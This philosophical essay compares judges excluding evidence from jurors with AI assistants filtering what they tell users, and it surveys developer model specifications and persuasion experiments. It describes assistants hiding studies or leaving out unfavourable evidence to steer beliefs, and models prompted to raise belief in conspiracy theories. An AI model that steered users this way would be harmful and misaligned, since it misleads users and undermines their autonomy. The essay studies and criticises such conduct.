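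Some of the judges who heard the tape wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case, and one added and ticked a box labelled "recuse self". Withdrawing is a sensible way to protect the litigants because someone who hasn't heard the tape then decides the case, but it leaves the first judge's beliefs unchanged.

Steiner-Dillon suggests that courts consider having one judge rule on admissibility before trial and a second try the case without access to the first judge's record. Wittlin would do this only for the most harmful evidence and have magistrate judges screen it. Under either arrangement, a colleague would decide what the trial judge could see, as judges now do for jurors. It would be odd to say that the court system had adopted either arrangement for the trial judge's benefit.

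### The insult in a double standard

Wittlin also argues for binding judges because a system that trusts them with everything and jurors with much less implies that judges are better thinkers, or that rules are for other people. She calls this a small but significant harm. Her argument bears on the view that paternalism lies in what an act implies about people. It would give us a reason to bind even Hercules, the judge of superhuman ability whom the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined.

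This supports the view, shared by Cornell, that jurors may have something to resent even when no one is trying to do them good. But on Wittlin's argument, the insult to jurors comes from treating them differently from judges, not from withholding evidence. If judges followed the same rules, most of the harm would disappear, although jurors would hear no more than they do now.

Dufraimont doubts that the comparison with judges matters much. In her view, a rule that corrects a real weakness in jurors' reasoning is justified even if judges have the same weakness. She concedes that rules based on jury control are "somewhat paternalistic", because they measure jurors against a standard of good fact-finding and assume that they fall short. Paternalism in this sense means distrust of jurors' reasoning, and she judges such a rule by whether it will "improve the accuracy of jury verdicts", not by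 whether it serves jurors' own good.

Distrust of juries also has a long history, and for most of it judges dealt with bad verdicts directly. Until *Bushell's Case* in 1670, English judges could fine or imprison jurors who insisted on acquitting someone the judges thought guilty, as happened to the jurors who acquitted Sir Nicholas Throckmorton of treason in 1554. Dufraimont explains that even after 1670, a judge could refuse a verdict, ask the jurors how they had reached it, argue with them and send them back to think again.

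Judges lost most of these powers between the middle of the eighteenth century and the end of the nineteenth, and the modern rules of evidence took shape over roughly the same period. The historian John Langbein argues that once judges could no longer correct a bad verdict, they needed to prevent one. If he is right, the rules were a new way to do what judges had once done by punishing jurors, which was clearly not meant to protect the jurors. Dufraimont makes an exception for hearsay, which judges in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries objected to mainly because the absent speaker had taken no oath and faced no cross-examination. Courts may also keep a rule for reasons other than its original purpose, so the history is only moderate evidence about why they keep these rules today.

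### What jurors get wrong

Goldman's argument depends on jurors badly misjudging particular kinds of evidence. Jurors in general seem to do well. The Chicago Jury Project studied thousands of American criminal trials from the 1950s and found, by Dufraimont's account, that judge and jury agreed on the outcome in 75 percent of them. When they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. This level of agreement makes it hard to believe that jurors are wildly irrational, though it doesn't prove that either judge or jury was right.

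Dufraimont thinks confessions offer the best case for protecting juries from error. False confessions contributed to 27 percent of the original convictions in the first 130 American cases in which DNA evidence cleared a prisoner, yet most people believe that nobody confesses falsely unless tortured. A juror who hears a confession made under pressure is therefore likely to trust it too much. Excluding it will often bring her closer to the truth, so Goldman's premise looks sound here. But the Canadian Supreme Court, which gave this risk of error as one reason for excluding involuntary confessions, was responding to the problem of innocent people in prison.

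Hearsay looks much less dangerous. The few experiments that Dufraimont cites suggest that mock jurors already give it little weight. If so, excluding it prevents no serious error and may only deprive jurors of useful evidence.

Old convictions, the philosophers' most important example, fall somewhere in between. Two Canadian experiments from the 1970s, by Doob and Kirshenbaum and by Hans and Doob, found that a criminal record strongly affected people's judgments of guilt, though both used only short written descriptions of a case. Wistrich and colleagues note that the first experiment found this effect even though a judge's instructions limited how participants could use the record. A later Canadian experiment by Rose found no effect on individual verdicts. In Britain, Lloyd-Bostock found that a recent conviction for a similar crime made mock jurors think the defendant more likely to be guilty,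 while a conviction for a different kind of crime seemed, if anything, to make them less likely to convict. Dufraimont concludes that the research suggests an improper influence but doesn't clearly establish one.

Another problem is that more experiments of this kind wouldn't show whether jurors become too suspicious when they hear of a defendant's record. A recent conviction for a similar crime may be real evidence of guilt, so jurors who become more suspicious on hearing of it aren't necessarily making a mistake. To identify an overreaction, a researcher has to know how suspicious jurors ought to be, and the invented cases in these experiments have no true answer to compare with the jurors' beliefs. The experiments can show that jurors respond to a record, and sometimes that they disobey an instruction about it, but not that they would have been nearer the truth without it. That depends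 on the size of their error, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

Individual mock jurors also don't behave quite like juries. Wistrich and colleagues cite an experiment by Kerwin and Shaffer in which groups that deliberated were less likely than individuals to let forbidden testimony affect their verdict, though they describe the evidence on this as mixed. If deliberation helps people disregard forbidden evidence, studies of people who read a case alone will exaggerate the need to exclude it.

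The philosopher Larry Laudan proposed in 2006 that fact-finders should see all reliable, relevant and non-redundant evidence, except for kinds that juries tend to overrate. Hedden, in *Should Juries Deliberate?*, thinks this exception applies more often than Laudan supposed. They disagree mostly about how often jurors make mistakes, since both would accept excluding evidence if it made fact-finding more accurate.

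Hedden would restrict jurors much further by stopping them from discussing the case. Jurors who talk influence one another, so their twelve votes are no longer independent. He suggests, for example, having jurors vote without discussion, or averaging their separate estimates of the probability of guilt. An average can be more accurate than most of the individual estimates, so the court might reach the truth more often without any change in what each juror believes. Individual jurors might even lose a little, since discussion slightly improves their memory of the trial. Hedden notes that mock jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict were more satisfied than those who could decide by majority, but he thinks that a procedure's effects on jurors' satisfaction "pale in significance compared to their effects on accuracy". His proposal has the same kind of justification as excluding evidence,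 and it is plainly meant to help the court, not the jurors.

### Jurors who fill the gaps

Excluding a subject doesn't stop jurors from thinking about it. *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001) draws on video recordings of forty civil juries deliberating in Arizona, which is much closer to real practice than a questionnaire. It calls keeping jurors ignorant of facts that might influence them improperly "blindfolding." Blindfolding assumes that jurors won't consider a topic unless someone raises it at trial. The article casts doubt on this assumption, as Justice Souter did when he wrote that jurors notice gaps in a story. It also distinguishes conditions in which blindfolding is likely to help from those that need another approach.

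Suppose jurors in a road accident case wonder whether the driver has insurance. No one mentions it, so one juror assumes that an insurance company will pay and another that the driver will lose her house. At least one of them is wrong, and the judge could correct the mistake in a sentence. She would have good reason to do so if she cared only about whether the jurors' beliefs were true. But she may keep silent because the answer should have no bearing on who caused the accident, and she fears that it would affect the verdict. Silence can therefore be the right policy for the parties even though it leaves jurors with false beliefs.

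Guesses like these count against Goldman's argument in a way that the experiments on old convictions don't. Jurors who don't hear a piece of evidence often guess about it, and the guess may be worse than a misreading of the evidence would have been. A judge might do better to acknowledge the subject and explain why it doesn't matter. Unlike silence, that would also treat jurors as people who can follow a reason.

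### Exclusion without irrational jurors

The accuracy argument for excluding evidence has so far assumed that jurors draw the wrong conclusions from some of it. Two economic models show that exclusion can improve accuracy without that assumption.

In the first, *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012), jurors can be perfectly rational but find it an effort to work through evidence, so they do only as much as seems worthwhile to them. They may stop after the easy evidence, before they reach evidence that is more difficult but more informative.

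In their example, a juror must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles an hour. She starts out thinking every speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so if she guessed, she would be wrong half the time. Of the two pieces of evidence, the easy one would tell her whether the speed was below 20, and the hard one whether it was between 10 and 50.

If she studies only the easy evidence, she will be right about all speeds below 20. For all other speeds, she will say that the car was going faster than 50, so she will be wrong whenever its speed was between 20 and 50, which is 30 percent of the time. If she studies only the hard evidence, she will be wrong only when the speed was below 10, which is 10 percent of the time. If she studies both, she will never be wrong.

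Lester and colleagues then subtract 100 points from the juror for a wrong decision, 5 for the effort the easy evidence takes and 35 for the hard evidence.

| What the juror studies | Chance of a wrong decision | Average cost of mistakes | Cost of effort | Total cost to the juror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The easy evidence | 30% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| The hard evidence | 10% | 10 | 35 | 45 |
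| Both | 0% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

If the judge admits both kinds of evidence, the juror will study only the easy evidence, because that has the lowest total cost. If the judge excludes the easy evidence, she will study the hard evidence, because that has a cost of 45 and doing nothing has a cost of 50. Her chance of a mistake then falls from 30 percent to 10 percent.

The judge has improved the juror's belief but made her worse off by her own reckoning, since her total cost has risen from 35 to 45. The judge does this because what the people affected by the verdict have at stake far outweighs the juror's effort. Lester and colleagues conclude that such a judge "is not behaving paternalistically", and compare the judge to someone who has to get an agent to work harder. The juror has still gained epistemically, as a veritist could point out, but she would have chosen to forgo that gain, and the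 judge cared about it only for its effect on the decision.

The model also implies that a judge may sometimes do best to exclude *more* evidence from a more competent jury, contrary to the usual view that exclusion reflects distrust of jurors' competence. Lester and colleagues also object that the conventional account makes it hard to tell where sensible updating ends and undue bias begins, a difficulty shared by the experiments on old convictions. Their own account assumes only that people economise on mental effort, for which they find strong support in psychology. The model can't show how often real jurors stop at the easy evidence.

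Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, reach a similar result in a different way. They point out that jurors can learn both from the evidence itself and from a party's decision to present it. In one of their examples, someone robbed a shop at 10 p.m., and the defendant has a video showing him in a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. The video alone favours him a little, because he would have had to drive very fast to commit the robbery. But a jury might also wonder what sort of defendant would produce such a video.

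Suppose an innocent defendant withholds the video because he fears the jury will take it for a guilty man's alibi, while a guilty defendant shows it because he expects it to impress them. If the jury assumes that only innocent people would show such a video, it will become more confident of innocence just when the defendant is guilty. More evidence then leaves the jury further from the truth because people guessed wrongly about one another, even though no one reasoned badly.

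Bull and Watson therefore recommend that a court which wants to guard against the worst case exclude evidence if it proves less by itself than a jury might infer from someone's decision to present it. For simplicity, they treat the jury's verdict as its estimate of the probability, so we can't use their model to determine whether courts care about beliefs or only about decisions. Both models show that a court can exclude evidence to improve accuracy without thinking jurors foolish. That weakens the case for calling exclusion paternalism on Shiffrin's account, which requires the judge to think her own judgment better than the jurors'.

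### Sparing jurors distress

Limiting evidence to protect jurors' feelings would be a much clearer case of paternalism than excluding an old conviction. If the prosecutor in a murder trial has forty photographs of the victim's body, a judge might allow only three because she doesn't want the jurors to have nightmares. This would be ordinary paternalism, because she would be withholding the rest for the jurors' own peace of mind, without asking them, and her reason wouldn't depend on whether the defendant gains or loses.

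Rule 403 doesn't list distress to jurors among the dangers that can justify excluding evidence. A judge who wanted to keep out the other thirty-seven photographs would have to say that they were needlessly repetitive, or that they risked what the drafters' notes call "inducing decision on a purely emotional basis". Both reasons concern the trial, but she might also privately want to spare the jurors distress. On Grill's account, that reason would be paternalistic even though the official ones were not.

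The two concerns would be easy to tell apart if one terrible photograph were the only proof of how the victim died. A judge who cared about the verdict would show it to the jurors, however much it upset them, while one who cared mainly about the jurors would at least hesitate.

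## What AI assistants leave out of their answers, and for whose sake

An AI assistant leaves out almost everything it could include in an answer, mostly to keep the answer short enough to read. Only a few of these omissions resemble a judge's decision to exclude an old conviction from a trial, which removes one item for a reason the judge can give. For this comparison, an assistant filters when it purposely leaves out relevant information it could have given the user, and not just to keep the answer short.

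### Summarising and filtering

Suppose a user asks for half a page on a sleeping pill. The assistant reports that the pill helps people fall asleep slightly faster, lists the common side effects and mentions that most trials were short. It leaves out the tables, the doses and a dozen minor studies. This is ordinary summarising, and it doesn't interfere with the user's inquiry, because what the assistant omits supports the same conclusions and the user can ask for more.

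Now suppose she asks whether the pill causes dementia. One small early study found a link, but several much larger studies have since found none. The assistant expects her to give the early study far too much weight, so it mentions only the later ones. When she asks whether any study has found a link, it changes the subject. This is filtering, and it closely resembles Goldman's example, because the assistant withholds relevant evidence to give her a more accurate belief.

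A harder case is an assistant that leaves the early study out of its first answer but describes it fully if she asks. She is freer than jurors, who can't get an excluded conviction by asking for it, but she won't ask about a study unless she suspects it exists. The same answer, word for word, could be just a short summary if the assistant left the study out because it adds little to the later ones, or mild filtering if the aim was to keep her from misreading it.

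The number of omissions in an answer doesn't show whether it summarizes the evidence or filters it. Suppose six independent studies bear on whether a supplement works. Three of them each double the odds that it does, and the other three each halve them. Someone who starts at even odds and reads all six ends at even odds. A summary that describes one study from each side also leaves her at even odds, although it omits four studies. An answer that omits only the three unfavourable studies moves her to odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.89, even though every sentence in it is true.

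Assistants also leave things out by accident. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries by ten language models against the scientific texts they summarised. The models often dropped details that limited a study's conclusions, even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly. These omissions may mislead readers as much as deliberate filtering would, but they aren't paternalism, because nobody chose them for the readers' benefit or anyone else's. The same is true of plain mistakes, such as the wrong voting information that chatbots gave in a test NPR reported in November 2026.

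### The rules that developers publish

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values behind the current version, dated October 29, 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

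In the new text of its Model Spec, OpenAI writes that a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they didn't anticipate. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). This is close to Shiffrin's account of paternalism.

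OpenAI's Spec gives the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise considerations she may have overlooked and help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. OpenAI therefore wants GPT to tell a user more when she seems likely to make a mistake, whereas a judge who expects evidence to lead jurors into a mistake keeps it from them.

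That passage concerns choices more than beliefs. An assistant could leave the decision about the sleeping pill entirely to the user and still keep the early study from her. OpenAI (2025) addressed omissions more directly in the previous October's version of the Spec. It classed deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding of the truth as lying by omission, which the model should avoid by default. The February version, announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), already barred the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or leaving out certain viewpoints. OpenAI has since replaced both versions, but Mowshowitz compared the newest text with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

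Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that GPT may take a side on a contested question when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach such questions objectively. It also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. That rule matters for filtering because an assistant can flatter someone without saying anything false, by leaving out whatever she would dislike.

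The October version adds rules about what the model remembers from earlier conversations. GPT shouldn't use or mention information merely because it is available, and should weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is out of date, open to misreading or unsuitable for the audience. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and GPT should fully and correctly answer questions about how it used context. Jurors get nothing comparable and may never learn that a judge excluded anything.

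Anthropic published a constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. Under it, Claude should share relevant information by default, but Anthropic names three considerations that can outweigh this: the information isn't useful enough, it would endanger third parties, or the business deploying Claude has a legitimate reason to withhold it. Anthropic also forbids Claude to create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favor autonomy.

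Anthropic also wants Claude to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones, though it warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. It compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who all serve people on different sides. The comparison with a judge is about neutrality and professional reticence, and doesn't authorize Claude to decide what evidence a user is fit to see.

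Both companies wrote their rules on omission mainly with deception in mind, which leaves a gap where evidence is withheld to prevent a false belief, as Goldman's judge does. If an assistant hides the early dementia study and the user comes to believe, correctly, that the pill is safe in this respect, the assistant hasn't misled her about the pill. But it may have misled her about the research, since she now thinks that nobody ever found a link. Anthropic's default in favour of sharing covers this case better than its ban on misleading people, because Anthropic doesn't list the risk that a user will misjudge something among its reasons for withholding information.

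Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app have mostly been a list of outputs to avoid, such as instructions for suicide and false statements that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. They concern harm more than the selection of evidence. Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a research paper that doesn't bind Google's products. They argue that AI systems increasingly curate the information people receive, and should be demonstrably competent, open to being proved wrong and epistemically virtuous.

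Marchal and colleagues expect future assistants to anticipate what users need. They also imagine assistants working as archivists, reorganising stores of knowledge and so affecting what later generations can easily find. Both changes would make filtering harder to notice. Someone who receives an unrequested morning briefing has much less to compare it with than someone who types a question and knows roughly what a full answer should cover.

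All these documents state what companies intend, and their models may not behave as intended. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The documents are therefore better evidence of what companies think they may withhold, and why, than of how often their assistants withhold it.

### Sorting omissions by whom they protect

The jury debate turned on whose good a judge has in mind, and the same question divides an assistant's omissions into four groups.

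| Whom the omission protects | Example of what the assistant withholds | Is it paternalism toward the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | Instructions for making a nerve agent | No |
| The user's welfare | Methods of suicide | Yes, but not epistemic |
| The user's own beliefs | A study that the user would overrate | Yes, and epistemic |
| The business deploying the assistant | A competitor's lower price | No |

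The most rigid rules protect people other than the user. OpenAI's red lines, the limits it won't let anyone override, cover severe harms such as helping someone build biological or chemical weapons, and Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 version leaves them unchanged. A chemist who only wants to understand how a nerve agent works may learn less because of this rule. But the reason for the rule is still Mill's principle about harm to others, which would apply just as strongly if the chemist were certain to understand the full answer.

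Rules that protect the user's welfare are ordinary paternalism. When an assistant refuses to describe methods of suicide to an adult, the purpose is to keep her alive, not to make her beliefs about the methods more accurate. Paternalism toward minors is less controversial, since many people who reject it for adults accept it for children. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified in August 2026 which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers. That clarification concerns how the model behaves toward them more than which facts it tells them.

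One rule can belong to both groups. The first version of the Model Spec, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec* discusses, had a single rule on "information hazards" that covered self-harm and weapons capable of mass harm. On Grill's approach, withholding a recipe for poison is paternalistic when paired with concern for a user who might swallow it, but not when paired with concern for someone she might give it to. The assistant often can't tell whether a user would take the poison herself or give it to someone else.

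Some omissions protect a user without withholding anything from her. In an example KIberblick describes from the new Spec, a woman has told GPT that she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. GPT must leave out the pregnancy, which keeps the news from her colleagues but not from her. Leaving spoilers out of film recommendations at a user's request isn't paternalistic either, because she has consented.

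The clearest rule meant to improve a user's own understanding concerns tutoring. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec describes a case in which a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor and give hints instead of answers. A student then tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI preferred a reply in which the model keeps working through the problem with her. The model withholds the answer, against the student's stated wish, so that she will understand more. Unless she accepted this when she signed up, it is epistemic paternalism under any definition that requires concern for her good.

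Even so, a tutor is very different from a judge who excludes evidence. The student knows the tutor is holding back the answer. She can look it up elsewhere, and the tutor will be glad if she works it out. An assistant that hides a misleading study can't be as open, because telling the user what it has hidden would defeat the purpose.

The other possible cases of paternalism involve mixed reasons or turn out to be summarising. When Claude doesn't volunteer an opinion on abortion, this may protect users from being swayed by a machine they trust too much, but it also protects Anthropic from charges of bias and protects public debate from the influence of a single voice that speaks to millions of people. An assistant that gives a fringe theory one sentence and the accepted theory five paragraphs may simply be representing the evidence accurately. When GPT ignores an outdated memory, the purpose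 is mostly to prevent its own mistakes.

Some rules firmly discourage filtering for the sake of beliefs. The August 2026 update also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises in a user's question. A model that points out the error gives the user more to think about. The third group is therefore small, at least in the written rules. Apart from tutoring, developers mostly want their assistants to address likely misunderstandings by explaining, and to leave information out only because of danger, privacy or the needs of paying customers.

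Those customers account for the fourth group. A shop can deploy an assistant that discusses only the shop's own products, and the user loses relevant information for the shop's benefit. OpenAI limits its own commercial influence through a public commitment, described in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), not to optimise answers for revenue. OpenAI also writes there that it doesn't want models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, because training them to choose which instructions to obey by the company's view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

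An example in Anthropic's constitution shows how a business reason can overlap with concern for users' beliefs. An airline tells its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather, even if customers ask. Anthropic acknowledges that this could look like withholding relevant information, but thinks a new employee would guess that the airline wants to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about delays. A customer who hears about a storm might wrongly conclude that her flight won't leave. The airline wants to prevent that mistake, partly because she would blame the airline for it.

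Whether this counts as epistemic paternalism depends on the same question that Jackson asked about judges, which here is whether the airline would still keep quiet about the weather if customers' false beliefs never cost it anything. It probably wouldn't. Anthropic also wants Claude to tell the customer that it can't discuss the subject, so that she can check a forecast herself. In England, a juror who researched the case herself could go to prison.

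### How an assistant's choices change beliefs

Goldman's argument depends on evidence that people misjudge certain material so badly that they would be better off without it. Research on AI assistants has instead mostly measured how far an assistant can change people's beliefs when someone tells it which view to promote.

Marchal and colleagues cite several such experiments as evidence that language models already affect what people think. In one from 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave people an online quiz with money at stake. A persuader in a chat window, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer to some questions and a wrong answer to others. Claude was more persuasive than the humans, and it made people more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. Quiz questions have known answers, unlike the invented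 cases in most jury experiments, so the researchers could tell whether a change of mind was an improvement.

In early 2026 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported three experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory. A version without the usual safeguards was about as effective at raising belief in the theories as at lowering it, and the standard version did much the same. But when told to use only accurate information, the model became far worse at raising belief.

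A model restricted to accurate information can still mislead, but only by choosing which facts to mention, as in the example of the six studies. Costello's results suggest that this is much harder than misleading people with falsehoods, at least about conspiracy theories, which have few persuasive facts in their favour. A one-sided selection might do much more damage on a question with a great deal of evidence on both sides, such as whether a moderate drinker should stop.

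The largest study, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), measured people's opinions rather than their accuracy. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the training and prompting methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. People seem to respond to the amount of evidence an assistant offers without being able to check much of it, which gives whoever selects the evidence considerable influence.

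None of these three studies compared an assistant that withholds a misleading item with one that presents it and explains its weakness. That comparison matters because explanation is the obvious alternative to filtering. In the earlier arithmetic, excluding a conviction helped only a juror who greatly overrated it. If an explanation made her overrate it sufficiently less, she would be closer to the truth than if she had never heard of it.

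A researcher could test this with questions that have known answers but that most people find hard. One group would see all the evidence, another would see it without the misleading item, and a third would see the item with a short explanation of what is wrong with it. The researcher would compare how far each group's answers were from the truth. Questions on related subjects would show whether leaving out the item had also made people worse informed about those.

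The same experiment could ask people what they think of the withholding, ideally both before and after it happens. Asking how much they like the assistant is a poor substitute. In the conspiracy experiments, participants rated the model that argued for the theories more favourably than the one that argued against them, and came away trusting AI more. That model had made their beliefs worse, and they didn't know what it had left out.

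## Whether the courtroom justification carries over to AI assistants

Suppose a newspaper reports that a violinist went deaf in one ear two days after taking her first tablet of a new migraine drug. The story is true and hard to forget. The newspaper mentions in passing that she had been taking large doses of aspirin for weeks. In trials, 4 of the 20,000 people who took the drug suddenly lost some hearing, as did 3 of the 20,000 who took a placebo. The best estimate of the extra risk is therefore 1 in 20,000, and the true figure may be zero. Someone who has just read about the violinist might put the risk at 1 in 100.

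Three people ask an AI assistant for individual reports of people who lost their hearing after taking the drug: a curious reader who has never had a migraine, a patient deciding whether to take it, and a doctor with 300 migraine patients. The assistant expects all of them to overrate the violinist's story, so it gives them the trial results and doesn't mention her. Its designer defends this by pointing out that judges keep a defendant's old convictions from jurors for the same reason.

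### What the comparison can support

The defence fails for the curious reader, for the following reasons:

1. Keeping evidence from jurors either is paternalism toward them or isn't.
2. If it isn't, it can't show that paternalism is sometimes justified.
3. If it is, the defendant's stake in the verdict is enough to justify it, whether or not jurors also benefit.
4. So the practice supports withholding evidence only where someone other than the believer has a comparable stake in what the believer concludes.
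5. Nobody else has such a stake in what a curious reader thinks about a migraine drug.

The argument depends most on the claim that the defendant's stake is enough to justify keeping evidence from jurors. This holds even when the prosecution's case is so weak that the jury would acquit anyway, because judges rule on evidence before anyone knows how the jurors will vote, and a rule that protects defendants has to cover some who turn out not to have needed it.

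The patient has a lot at stake, but the risk is to her own health, so protecting her might justify the filter as ordinary paternalism. Courtroom practice doesn't support that justification either, because judges don't exclude old convictions to protect jurors' health. Only the doctor's case involves other people in the way a trial does.

None of this proves that the filter is wrong, because the designer has lost only one justification and may have others. Ear piercing, for example, is acceptable, even though it would be a bad argument to defend it by saying that surgeons may cut people.

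### Gains in truth, whoever benefits

Goldman asked whether withholding evidence leaves people with more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Jackson separates this from the question of whether the practice is right once moral and practical reasons count too. Goldman's argument doesn't depend on who benefits, so it doesn't matter that the defendant gains most. If jurors get closer to the truth without an item they would misread, a curious reader probably does too.

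This is a fair reply, but it makes the courts useful only as a source of psychological evidence, and not a very good one. The experiments don't settle whether jurors who hear of an old conviction end up further from the truth, and they are even weaker evidence about how readers judge migraine drugs. A designer who wants to know whether readers are better off without hearing about the violinist should test readers on drug stories and compare their beliefs with the clinical trial results.

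An action also isn't permissible just because it would make someone's beliefs more accurate. If a neighbour entered your house uninvited to correct mistakes in your encyclopedia, he might improve your beliefs, but you would still want him to leave. Jackson notes that several philosophers deny that there are epistemic reasons for action. If they are right, the accuracy of the reader's beliefs can't settle what the assistant should do, even from a purely epistemic point of view.

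### When the question changes

A court gives jurors a question, and their job ends once they answer it. Simpson accepts that withholding evidence can work well in that setting, but he warns against using it as a general model, because people's questions often change as they learn. In his example, you overhear a woman in a library say that she wants to read about the Vietnam War. You know the subject and want to help, so you hide the one unreliable book until she leaves. But she may discover that she is really interested in war photography, or in the battles her father fought in, and the unreliable book might have been a good place to start.

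The curious reader might likewise begin with the migraine drug and end up wondering how newspapers choose their health stories. The violinist would then be an excellent example, but the reader wouldn't know about her if the assistant had filtered her out. The patient's question is less likely to change, because she has to decide whether to take the tablets, and a doctor checking a dose may want a single number. So users differ from jurors only by degree in how fixed their questions are, and the difference counts most against filtering for people who are just exploring.

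Simpson would rather consult people than control what they see. His model is a chess coach who knows what a pupil needs to learn but lets her say what she is ready for that day. He makes an exception when consulting someone would derail their learning, such as when the person has an appetite for misleading information. He also admits that we can't ask every internet user individually what interests them.

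An AI assistant can do very nearly that, because it talks to each user separately and can ask the reader in one line whether she wants striking cases, overall risks or both. Judges can't consult jurors about an old conviction without revealing it. That reason for not asking doesn't apply to the assistant, since the reader has already said she wants individual reports.

### What else the story is evidence for

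Withholding evidence to protect someone's belief on one question can damage her beliefs on others. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi gives the example of a murder. Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green, and he wants Peacock to know it too. Wadsworth's fingerprints were on the weapon, he has no alibi, and Green was about to report him for insurance fraud. Mustard also knows that someone saw Green's former wife, Scarlett, leaving the mansion that evening. Peacock has heard about the couple's bitter divorce, and Mustard thinks it prejudices her against Scarlett. So he tells her everything except the sighting, and she correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it.

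But unlike Mustard, Peacock knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. Had she also known about the sighting, she would have correctly concluded that Scarlett was in on the fraud, so Mustard has kept her from forming one true belief while giving her another.

The violinist's story could work the same way. Suppose the curious reader's father takes large doses of aspirin for his arthritis and has begun to complain of ringing in his ears. Aspirin at those doses can affect hearing, and the line about the violinist's aspirin might have made the reader think of him. Although the story is misleading about the migraine drug, it could have helped her understand her father's symptoms, which the assistant didn't consider.

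Joshi treats judges as a special case. A criminal trial exists to decide whether the defendant is guilty, and he thinks jurors' mistakes about anything else, such as the defendant's character, matter very little by comparison. The restriction also applies only in court, and jurors can look into whatever they like once the trial is over. But he makes the exception for judges because the verdict is so important, and the curious reader has no verdict to give. Her father's hearing matters more to her than the safety of a drug she will never take.

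One might object that withholding evidence can also have good side effects. Joshi answers that people are generally good at seeing where evidence points, so on balance they lose by having less of it. This answer is not entirely convincing for items that an assistant withholds because people misread them. A reader who overrates the violinist's story may also become needlessly afraid of other new drugs, and hiding the story would prevent that too. Joshi also appeals to responsibility. If Peacock never reports Scarlett and the police convict an innocent woman, Mustard is partly to blame, and he can't excuse himself by pointing to some other belief that he improved.

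Joshi also argues that human experts are badly placed to foresee such effects. A climate scientist who withholds a finding would have to make judgments outside her field to tell what it would have taught people about economics. This worry applies less to a general-purpose assistant, which has some knowledge of both migraine drugs and aspirin. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may also know about the father, but only if the reader has mentioned him.

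Goldman thought only an expert could be justified in this kind of interference. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, replies that expertise isn't enough. He imagines a distinguished mathematician who advises a young colleague to work through a famous problem as if nobody had solved it. A week later she forgets her own advice and tells him the solution. She knows all the mathematics but isn't paying attention to what he needs. An assistant could likewise have all the facts about the drug but too little information about the reader to establish that she is better off without the story.

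### Ahlstrom-Vij's two conditions

A designer could look for a general test of when such interference is justified, instead of relying on the comparison with courts. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) gives the fullest defence of such interference in *Epistemic Paternalism*. He argues that people overestimate their own reasoning, so they see why others should accept help with it but not why they themselves should. If he is right, offering the reader advice on how to interpret drug stories may not help, because she will think she doesn't need it.

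Ahlstrom-Vij sets two conditions that together are enough to justify interfering. The first, as Croce quotes it, is that the interferer must be able to show that "it is highly likely that everyone does or will benefit", compared with the relevant alternatives. The second is that non-epistemic reasons must either support the interference or be neutral.

The first condition is very hard for an assistant with many users to meet because it covers everyone. Suppose one user in 10,000 is like the reader whose father takes too much aspirin, and would be harmed more than helped by not seeing the story. If a million people ask about the drug, withholding the story will leave about 100 of them worse off. If the same proportion of jurors would be worse off for not hearing some item, only about one twelve-person jury in 800 would include such a juror. An assistant could do better by treating users differently,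 but it would need evidence about each of them.

Jackson (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Epistemic Permissivism, and Standpoint Epistemology*, gives another reason to doubt that everyone benefits. She argues that people with the same evidence can reasonably reach different conclusions, because some care more about finding truths and others about avoiding errors. A judge may therefore mistake a reasonable reading of the evidence for a misreading. The patient might reasonably be slower than the assistant to rule out a link between the drug and deafness, particularly if trials have missed rare harms before. But the patient could not reasonably conclude that the risk is 1 in 100, because that would have meant about 200 extra cases among the 20,000 people who took the drug, and there was one.

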